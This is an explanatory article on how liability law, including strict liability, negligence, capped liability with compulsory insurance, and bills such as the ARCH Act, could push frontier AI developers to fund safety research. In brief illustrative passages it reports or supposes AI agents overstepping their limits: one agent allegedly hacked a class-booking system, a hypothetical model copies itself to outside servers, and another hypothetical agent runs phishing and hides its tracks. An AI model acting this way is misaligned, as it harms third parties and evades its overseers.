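# Liability for AI harms as an incentive to invest in safety research

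## How the threat of damages is meant to pay for safety research

Liability for AI harms is the legal duty of whoever builds or runs an AI system to pay for the damage it does. Its usual purpose is to compensate victims, but a company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. Much of preventing AI accidents is research, because many of the methods do not exist yet. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Some lawyers and economists therefore see the threat of damages as a way to get the companies that create the risk to fund that research. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

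### What a court can order a developer to pay

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people claim money from whoever is responsible for harming them. In the United States, it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

The usual claim is negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law recognises. A case can fail on causation alone, because the harm must be one that would not have happened without the breach and that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

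Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, and apply a version of it to companies that sell defective products. Whether either rule applies to AI is unsettled. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

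A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property owes the neighbour $3,000, and may owe more for pain and suffering if a person was hurt. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they do so only in exceptional cases where the defendant behaved especially badly.

### The economics of precaution

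The standard account of how these rules change behaviour comes from the economics of accidents, and the Harvard economist Steven Shavell sets it out compactly in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Put in terms of AI, a developer chooses how much to spend on precaution; call the amount x. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. If the accident happens, the developer owes damages of H. Its expected cost is then

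x + p(x)H

and it picks the x that makes this sum smallest. Another dollar of precaution is worth spending for as long as it takes more than a dollar off p(x)H. If H equals all the harm done, the developer is minimising the same sum that society would want minimised, the cost of precaution plus the expected cost of accidents. Nobody has to tell it how careful to be.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives a numerical example in which an accident would cost 100. Its probability is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected accident losses gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so a strictly liable party takes moderate care. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces expected losses by only 2. Even in theory, then, liability reduces the risk from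 AI only to the point where the next reduction would cost more than it saves.

Negligence can lead to the same result. If the court sets the standard of reasonable care at the moderate level, a party that meets it spends 3 and owes nothing, which is better for it than any alternative. But the court needs much more information than under strict liability, where it only has to measure the loss. It must also find out how much care the defendant took and decide how much it should have taken, which requires knowing what the available precautions cost and how well they work. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in a 1947 case: a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of loss P times the size of the loss L. A court can often estimate all three reasonably well for a barge or a lorry, but even the developer may have to guess at them for an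 experimental method of controlling an AI model.

### A $50 million research programme

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm to other people, and a research programme costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. The programme would reduce expected harm from $100 million a year to $20 million. If the developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it saves $80 million a year in expected damages by spending $50 million, so it funds the programme voluntarily.

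The answer depends on the legal rule. The figures below are the developer's expected yearly costs in millions of dollars, assuming it meets any other standard of care the court applies.

| Rule | Without the programme | With the programme | Does the developer fund it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | 0 | 50 | No |
| Strict liability | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Negligence, and the court treats the programme as part of reasonable care | 100 | 50 | Yes |
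| Negligence, and the court does not | 0 | 50 | No |

Advocates of strict liability worry about the last row. Shavell points out that courts leave some kinds of care out of the negligence standard, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, because they cannot observe them or cannot judge the right amount. A party subject to negligence has no reason to spend on those kinds of care. Weil expects research to fall into this gap, because a court will ask whether a developer adopted well-established safety practices, and research looks for practices that nobody has established yet. This is a prediction about how judges and juries will behave. A court could in principle find that a reasonable developer would have run the research programme, and the third row shows that negligence would then work as well as strict liability in getting it funded.

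The $80 million saving also depends on how much of the damages the developer expects to pay. The programme pays for itself only if that amount is at least $6.25 billion of the $10 billion, since 0.8% of $6.25 billion is $50 million. The expected payment could be lower if, for example, the company might not have the money or victims might be unable to prove their case. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that AI harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, the companies that build applications on the models, the businesses that deploy them and the users. If victims could prove their case against the developer only half the time, the expected saving would drop to $40 million and would no longer cover the programme's cost.

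The p in the formula is the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the yearly risk at 0.5%, and thinks the programme would cut it to 0.1%, also expects to save $40 million and also declines to fund the programme. Liability corrects a developer that underestimates the risk only after an accident, unless someone more cautious, such as an insurer, charges for the risk beforehand.

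The example also simplifies by treating research as a precaution that the developer pays for each year and that reduces risk only in that year. A successful project may reduce risk for a long time and may also help competitors who read about it. Economists have extended the model to cover such research in other industries. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, found that liability leads polluters to the socially best choice of technology only under very restrictive conditions, and that spillovers, the benefits of research that go to firms that did not pay for it, distort the incentive to innovate. Jacob (2015), in *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law*, studied research that changes both the cost of care and the level of risk, and found that strict liability and negligence give different incentives to do it. The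 basic result, that both rules lead to the same ideal level of care, therefore does not automatically extend from precaution to research.

### How carefully, and how much

Risk depends on both how carefully people do something dangerous and how much of it they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, introduced this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity. A driver can take more care by slowing down for curves, or reduce activity by driving fewer miles. For an AI developer, care covers testing, safeguards and research, while activity covers how many powerful systems it builds and how widely it releases them.

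The two rules differ in how they treat the harm that remains after reasonable care. Careful drivers still hit people sometimes. Under negligence they pay nothing when that happens, so they don't count this risk when deciding whether to drive, but under strict liability they do. In the invented example, $20 million a year of expected harm remains after the research programme. A strictly liable developer counts that harm, so its product has to earn at least $70 million a year, over its other costs, to be worth running. Under a negligence rule that requires only the programme, $50 million is enough. A product earning $60 million would therefore stay on the market under negligence, but under strict liability it would be withdrawn or replaced with a safer version.

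Weil (2025) says in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth its risk. When someone driving an SUV runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would check whether the developer used established techniques of alignment (getting a system to do what its designers intend), but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

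Whether the product earning $60 million should leave the market is less clear than the arithmetic suggests, because the only benefit it counts is the developer's earnings. Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability is that AI models also benefit people who pay the developer nothing, and that a rule that leaves out those benefits can deter releases that would do more good than harm.

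### Customers and strangers

Liability would matter less if the market already rewarded safety, which it partly does when the potential victims are a firm's own customers. Shavell gives the example of a water heater that costs 10 to make. If it is built without care, the buyer also faces expected losses of 9, for a total cost of 19. Care adds 2 to the price but cuts expected losses to 3, for a total of 15. Buyers who know this choose the safer heater, and careless manufacturers go out of business without being sued. This fails when buyers cannot tell one manufacturer's risks from another's. Shavell assumes that ordinary customers understand little about the risks of complicated products such as cars, drugs and machines, and few people can judge the risks of an AI model better than those of a car.

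Even business customers may not give an AI company enough reason to invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors damage the firms' reputations but affect the supplier only through the fees it can negotiate. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of making the underlying model safer. The analysis is theoretical and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Still, the company that may underinvest is the one that trains the model, where much of the safety research would have to happen.

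Third-party harm falls on people who are neither customers nor users of the system, so they cannot put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported a minor case from Australia in 2026. A man asked his AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The customer got what he wanted, but the person who lost the place had no dealings with the developer and no way to press it for a better-behaved agent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, imagines a far more serious case, in which a model copies itself to outside servers during testing, before any customer has used it, and commits several major cybercrimes. Trout reads the economic literature as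 showing that liability matters most for accidents of this kind, where market discipline is weakest.

### Leaving the choice of research to the developer

A government that wants more safety research could also pay for it, and Trout lists tax incentives among the market-based proposals now in circulation. But such incentives are hard to target, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable or more useful. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Tsoy counts this as a safety investment, since it can teach a model to refuse to help with misconduct, but it also helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that people will pay for. A tax credit that covered it would subsidise the race to build better products, while one that excluded it would miss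 one of the most widely used safety methods. Either way, an official has to decide which work counts as safety research, and companies will have a reason to describe their work so that it qualifies.

Liability doesn't require such a line, because it depends on the harm a system causes. A court applying strict liability decides what damage the system did and who must pay. The developer could spend the $50 million in the example on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on a different architecture or on paying outsiders to attack the system before release. Any of these would save it the same $80 million if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, and it wouldn't matter if the work also improved the product. Weil emphasizes this advantage. Developers know their systems better than any agency does, and a regulator can require established practices but has no good way of ordering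 a company to discover new ones. Liability also doesn't require anyone to settle beforehand how dangerous AI is, which experts disagree about widely.

The claim is strongest for strict liability. Negligence still requires classification, because a judge or jury must decide which precautions a reasonable developer would have paid for. Weil would also still use prizes, subsidies and public money for research whose benefits spread to everyone, so someone would have to define what qualifies. And developers who are free to choose may not choose research, since a narrower release or a better contract may be the cheapest way to reduce what they owe in damages.

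There are four main views on this idea. Weil wants strict liability, with punitive damages for near misses, which are events that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. Others would cap developers' liability and require them to insure against it. Defenders of existing law think negligence can do most of what tort law should do here, while those who put regulation first doubt that any rule about paying after the harm can be the main safeguard. Ramakrishnan partly shares both of these last two views. These groups disagree about whether developers could pay, whether damages for near misses can substitute for damages for harms too large for any court to compensate, whether insurers can price and cover the risk, and whether liability would lead to the kind of research that is needed.

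## The case for strict liability as the main instrument

Weil sees a gap in negligence, under which a developer that took every precaution in common use owes nothing. This works well where the usual precautions are good enough, but he doubts that they are for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he supposes that OpenAI puts a new model through all the standard training and testing, and that someone then jailbreaks it (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) to run a massive internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

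### Charging for the risk that remains

In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic opposed the state's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, as it then stood and proposed something close to the negligence rule. It suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil replied that Anthropic had, in the same letter, called AI safety a nascent field whose best practices were still a matter for original research. A developer in such a field can follow best practice and still release something dangerous. The responsible course may be to do more research first, or to hold the model back until the field has advanced, but a best-practice rule gives the developer no reason to do either.

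Strict liability gives developers a reason to invest in safeguards beyond those already known. Suppose a developer has adopted every known safeguard, and its new model still has a 0.2% chance of doing $10 billion of harm in its first year, an expected loss of $20 million. Delaying the release to finish a new kind of safeguard would cost $12 million in lost profit and cut the chance to 0.05%, for an expected loss of $5 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing either way, so it has no financial reason to delay. Under strict liability, it owes damages without a court having to decide whether a reasonable company would have waited. The delay then saves $15 million in expected damages, more than the lost profit, so the developer waits.

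In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes strict liability as only one part of an alternative to prescriptive regulation. He would also require developers to carry insurance. He proposes punitive damages as well, because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

He concedes that some harms would escape any liability rule. Nobody could bring a tort suit over AI-driven election interference or misinformation. If a company published details that helped its rivals catch up, and the leading labs responded by rushing out careless products, the victims of a resulting accident could not sue the company that published the details. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still owe damages for injuring people in stricter countries, but courts there might find no assets to seize.

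### The comparison with blasting and tigers

Weil argues that courts should treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an "abnormally dangerous activity" that carries strict liability, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Many courts take their test for such activities from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the latest version, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage.

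Frontier AI meets the first condition if Weil is right that known safeguards may not be enough. But experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whereas no one disputes that dynamite is dangerous. A judge would have to take a position on AI's danger before applying the rule, which weakens the claim that liability works without anyone settling that question.

Courts also ask whether ordinary care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a manufacturer whose toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. He added that where care cannot prevent accidents, strict liability encourages a company to look for other ways to avoid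 them, such as moving, changing or reducing the activity. Weil's argument for research is similar. An AI developer would try to show that its accident, like the leak, came from an ordinary mistake, such as giving an agent a password it did not need. The comparison with blasting is stronger when a model pursues an aim that nobody gave it and no known method could have prevented this.

The common-usage condition is harder to meet. The Restatement's commentary treats power lines and gas mains as common, even where a single company runs them, because most people are connected to them. Only a few companies train frontier models, as only a few blast rock, but a great many people use the models, which makes them more like power lines.

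Even if a court accepted the comparison, the doctrine covers only physical harm to people and property, and only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner is strictly liable for a bite, but not if a visitor trips over the sleeping animal. The victims of Weil's internet scam lost money, so they would probably need a different rule.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Uncertainty about future rulings also weakens the incentive to fund safety research. Courts cannot announce a rule until a case reaches them, so a developer deciding today has to guess what judges will do years from now. Legislatures can set a rule in advance, so the comparison with blasting may be more useful as an argument for a new statute than as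 a claim about existing law.

### Why a test for defects falls short

Product liability also makes sellers pay for injuries without proof of carelessness, but only when the product was defective. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software and AI systems as products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and that this defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

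But Article 11 gives the manufacturer a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, when it released the product or while it still controlled it, would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it was unaware of the defect or followed industry practice. The rule is therefore stricter than negligence, but it still excuses a developer whose model has a dangerous tendency that no existing test could reveal, and those are the cases in which Weil most wants developers to pay. The defence also gives developers a small reason to avoid research, because a published method for detecting hidden defects would take the defence away from every company, including the one that invented the method.

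It is uncertain how far the defence will protect AI developers. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to let a bottler use the old directive's version of it after a mineral-water bottle exploded. The court reasoned that the danger of such bottles was well known, even though the bottler could not have found the flaw in that one. A claimant could argue that the tendency of AI models to misbehave unpredictably is also well known, even if no one could have found the particular fault. Member states may also remove the defence for specific kinds of product if they can justify doing so. The directive also compensates only individuals and excludes property they use exclusively for work, so it would not cover a company's losses if an AI agent shut down its factory.

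American product law has a similar gap. In many states, a person claiming a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If nobody knows how to prevent a failure, there may be no such design. The U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), a bill by Senator Dick Durbin known as the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers, but claims for defective design would also depend on the developer's failure to take reasonable care.

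### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures that would avoid the question of defects. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide whether it is one.

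Developers would be strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Many small accidents could together count as a catastrophe, because deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

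The Act covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, says the covered models are those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. But the bill applies that threshold to the company, so after one run of that size, a developer could also be liable for smaller models capable of causing a catastrophe. A company that reached the same capabilities with less computation would fall outside the Act.

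Liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. That developer can then recover the other developers' shares from them. A developer that releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run or modify it) is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants cause in the next five years. The Act voids any contract clause that makes a customer cover a developer's liability, and it overrides terms of service that limit liability or force victims into arbitration.

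Unlike Weil's scheme, the Act does not require developers to carry insurance or provide for punitive damages. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties, capped at $5 million per violation except in cases involving critical infrastructure. Harm below the thresholds mostly stays under existing law. An accident that does $900 million of property damage and injures nobody would usually be a negligence case, while at $1.1 billion the developer would be strictly liable. A family suing over one death could invoke strict liability only by showing that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year, unless the harm met another threshold. The Act therefore adds nothing for most near misses, which Weil considers the best opportunity to make developers pay for catastrophic risk. It applies strict liability mainly to the largest accidents, where the developer is most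 likely to run out of money.

### Bills on AI agents

Making AI companies pay for harms has support in both parties in Washington, but they disagree about the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, this is strict liability, but the Trump administration wants to rely on existing law, which mostly requires fault. The main federal hacking statute also requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable.

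Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, for comment before formal introduction. It would make developers liable for harm done by AI agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Its announced purpose fits cases like the Australian fitness class, where the person who lost a place would have no claim under the ARCH Act.

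A rival Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, also covered by Stanciuc, would make developers liable if they did not take reasonable steps to restrict their models' ability to hack. Having used every known limit would be a good defence under this bill, but it would not be a defence under the CLAIM Act as Stanciuc describes it.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, sits between these approaches. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so that a careful user would not notice. Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended or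 could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. For torts that depend on state of mind, the bill presumes that the agent had whatever intention a jury would infer from the same conduct in a human, unless the developer shows otherwise.

A negligence rule could test whether the AI itself, rather than its developer, acted with reasonable care. Under such a rule, a developer would usually owe nothing if its AI driver behaved as well as a careful human and still hit someone. Developers would therefore have a reason to fund research that makes agents behave as well as a careful person, but little reason to go further.

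### The cost of insuring twice

Many tort scholars favour strict liability because AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove fault. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that they have overlooked its effect on the cost of insurance. Many victims already have health insurance that pays for their injuries. If the developer also has to pay, its liability insurance covers the same injuries, and customers pay for that second policy through higher prices. Courts may eventually adopt Geistfeld's views, because he leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

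Suppose an AI product causes injuries that cost each user an average of $10 a year, and health insurance covers them for a premium of $11. Strict liability makes the developer more careful and brings the injuries down to $8, so the health premium falls to $8.80. But the product's price rises by $12, with $8 for damages and $4 for lawyers and administration. Users get $8 back in damages on average, so their net cost is $12.80, up from $11. If the extra care had cut injuries to $6, with legal costs falling in proportion, their net cost would have been $9.60 and strict liability would have left them better off.

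The case for strict liability therefore depends on how much safer it makes the product, which Geistfeld's argument leaves open. His argument also gives victims less reason to accept the status quo than it might appear. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, notes that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products. Users who already have insurance therefore have no financial reason to choose safer ones, so someone else has to bear the cost. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI systems, regardless of fault.

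The objection is strongest for frequent injuries to a product's own users, such as passengers in self-driving cars. Strangers hurt by someone else's AI agent do not pay the higher price for that agent. The ARCH Act would also rarely duplicate routine medical cover, because it applies only to catastrophes. Victims may sometimes be able to prove fault, which would weaken the original argument for strict liability. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without looking inside the system. Inferring fault is harder when the alleged fault is a failure to do research.

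### Users and deployers

A model's behaviour depends on its training, the business that deploys it and the user's instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents for deciding who pays when an agent does harm. If only the developer pays, a business that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts has less reason to supervise the agent.

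The ARCH Act reduces this problem but does not remove it. Deployers and users owe nothing under the Act. Victims can still sue them for negligence under other law, but have little reason to if the developer can pay in full. The institute defends the ban on passing liability to customers on the grounds that small firms can hardly test or fix the models they buy. But the ban also protects a large bank with its own engineers, which might be able to prevent some accidents more cheaply than the developer. The developer could still charge careless customers more, monitor how they use the model or cut them off.

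None of these options works once a developer has released a model's weights. If a start-up strips the safeguards from an open model and someone uses the modified model to cause a catastrophe, the start-up owes nothing under the Act unless it is itself a frontier developer. The original developer pays if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. That liability gives developers a reason to research safeguards that are hard to remove, but they might find it cheaper to stop releasing weights. Outside researchers would then lose access to weights they also use to study safety.

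Rhode Island's bill deals with this better, because the developer pays only if the user and any company that modified the model are innocent. Under a separate model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, with each one's share reflecting its contribution to the harm. Both bills preserve more of the deployer's incentive to take care than the ARCH Act does, but they give courts more to decide.

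### Benefits that nobody pays for

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The earlier example of a product earning $60 million a year illustrates the problem. The product needed a $50 million research programme and still left $20 million of expected harm, so a developer would withdraw it under strict liability but keep it on the market under negligence. Suppose the product also brings $40 million a year of benefits to people who never pay for it, such as patients helped by a discovery made with it. It is then worth $100 million to society and costs $70 million, so withdrawing it wastes $30 million a year.

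Weil answers that if the benefits of faster AI development outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace and pay for the harm. Society also charges steel and electricity producers for pollution, although their products are useful. This answers the general worry about innovation but not Ramakrishnan's point, because developers and customers will not count benefits that go to others who don't pay for them.

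But negligence is a poor way to reward those benefits. It leaves victims to bear the remaining harm, which amounts to a subsidy that grows with the product's danger, regardless of its usefulness. If the same product left $100 million of expected harm instead of $20 million, it would cost society $150 million and still be worth only $100 million. Under negligence, the developer would keep selling it because its own costs would still be $50 million. A government could impose strict liability and subsidise the unpaid benefits separately, but an official would then have to measure them. A narrower law could also limit the loss. Under the ARCH Act, a developer whose model has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe would expect to pay almost nothing extra, so it would have little reason to withhold a useful product.

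## The case for capped liability backed by compulsory insurance

The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes without ensuring that they can pay. Cristian Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes, and he accepts a cap on their liability because he thinks the insurance would otherwise cost too much. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain from such a rule. He wrote his first papers on the subject as an independent researcher, and he says the company did not fund his 2025 article.

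*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) sets out the basic scheme. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Strict liability would therefore cover many near misses that the ARCH Act leaves out. But Trout opposes Weil's punitive damages, so the developer would owe only for the harm it actually did. A near miss that did $5 million of damage would cost the developer $5 million, plus any resulting increase in its insurance premium.

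### Strict, exclusive, capped and insured

Trout wants strict liability because he thinks developers can prevent these accidents more cheaply than anyone else. The businesses that run a model can do less to prevent them as the model becomes more autonomous. A developer could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it.

Trout later argued that strict liability also makes preventing accidents a better investment for an insurer than winning lawsuits, the other way to reduce what it pays out. Under negligence, usual practice tends to set the standard. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would want them all to meet that standard, but it would have less interest in research that raised it, because its clients would then face new claims. Trout added that an insurer facing very high losses might support higher standards even under negligence.

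Exclusive liability means victims can sue only the developer. Otherwise, one accident could bring claims against the developer, the cloud provider and the business that deployed the model. If each had to insure against the same $2 billion accident, insurers would need to set aside money for three policies. Under exclusive liability, the same money can support one larger policy, and less of it goes to lawyers.

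Exclusive liability weakens deployers' incentives more than the ARCH Act does, because victims could not bring even a negligence claim against, say, a bank that carelessly gave an agent control of its payment system. However, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the party that pays under exclusive liability can generally still seek to recover money from others who were at fault. The bank would then have some reason to be careful, unless its contract with the developer ruled out such claims.

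Trout defends the cap by pointing out that a company's liability is already limited in practice, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If the law sets the cap well above a developer's assets and requires insurance, victims may collect more than they would from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap, and he thinks AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping them affordable. He also doubts that very large damages improve safety. He thinks raising the cap far above $200 billion, an illustrative figure he does not derive from data, would make developers build less without making them more careful.

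Compulsory insurance makes money available for victims, but Trout also wants it to correct for developers' optimism. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, a version of the winner's curse. With insurance, they pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk before any accident happens. The drawback is moral hazard, since an insured developer has less reason to take care. Trout expects the insurer to counter this by inspecting developers, advising them and funding safety research, as insurers have done in some industries but not in others.

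### The Price-Anderson Act

Trout and others take their model from nuclear power. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme for AI on the same model and introduce it in stages.

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because a major accident could have cost far more than they could insure against. Insurers pooled their resources to offer $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 then capped liability for an accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, and the federal government promised to pay the other $500 million. This history comes from a draft Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to Congress, which the commission's chairman,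 Hanson (2021), approved in *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*.

In 1966 Congress made operators give up most of their defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims had to prove only their loss, its value and its cause. In 1975 it began moving the government's share onto the industry by requiring operators to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any plant in the country. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, those pledges were worth $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they covered the whole $560 million, and the government's share for large reactors fell to zero.

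The sums are now much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these limits for a single accident:

| Source of money | Who pays | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the industry pool | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
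| Damage above these limits | Congress decides | None set |

The cap on liability is the total of these amounts, about $16.3 billion. Suppose an accident did $2.4 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would pay the remaining $1.9 billion, at $20 million per reactor. The owner of a well-run reactor a thousand miles away would pay as much per reactor as the owner of the plant that failed. To protect owners' finances, the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of the worst accidents might wait more than six years for all the money.

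The system's biggest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses to the families who did. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

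The insurers paid about $71 million for the accident, $42 million in claims and $29 million in expenses. The site had $140 million of private cover, so the other operators paid nothing. Insurance can therefore pay victims quickly after a modest accident. But no American accident has ever reached the industry pool, so nobody knows how well the pool would work after a severe one.

### Why operators inspect one another

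After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares the best practices it finds. Any company that insures with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, must join the institute. Trout cites a case from J. V. Rees's 1996 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, to show the institute's power. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

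Shared liability gives operators a reason to police one another, since they all pay for a severe accident at any plant. But Congress introduced shared liability four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and operators set up the institute only afterwards. Trout also credits peer pressure, the fear of losing public trust and the constant threat of stricter regulation. The mutual insurer that requires membership in the institute mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, so liability to victims was not their only financial reason to prevent accidents. AI developers who shared liability might not start inspecting one another until an accident prompted them to.

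### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say it subsidises nuclear power, because operators do not have to pay for the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which radiation escaped from three reactors and damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

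The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also collected plant owners' estimates for their most extreme possible accidents. In the draft that Hanson approved, the economic costs outside the plant range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. At the top of that range, costs would exceed today's cap by $40.5 billion. Congress has committed to considering further relief in such a case, but the law does not specify where the money would come from.

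Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide, and that taxpayers have paid very little. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government a modest profit.

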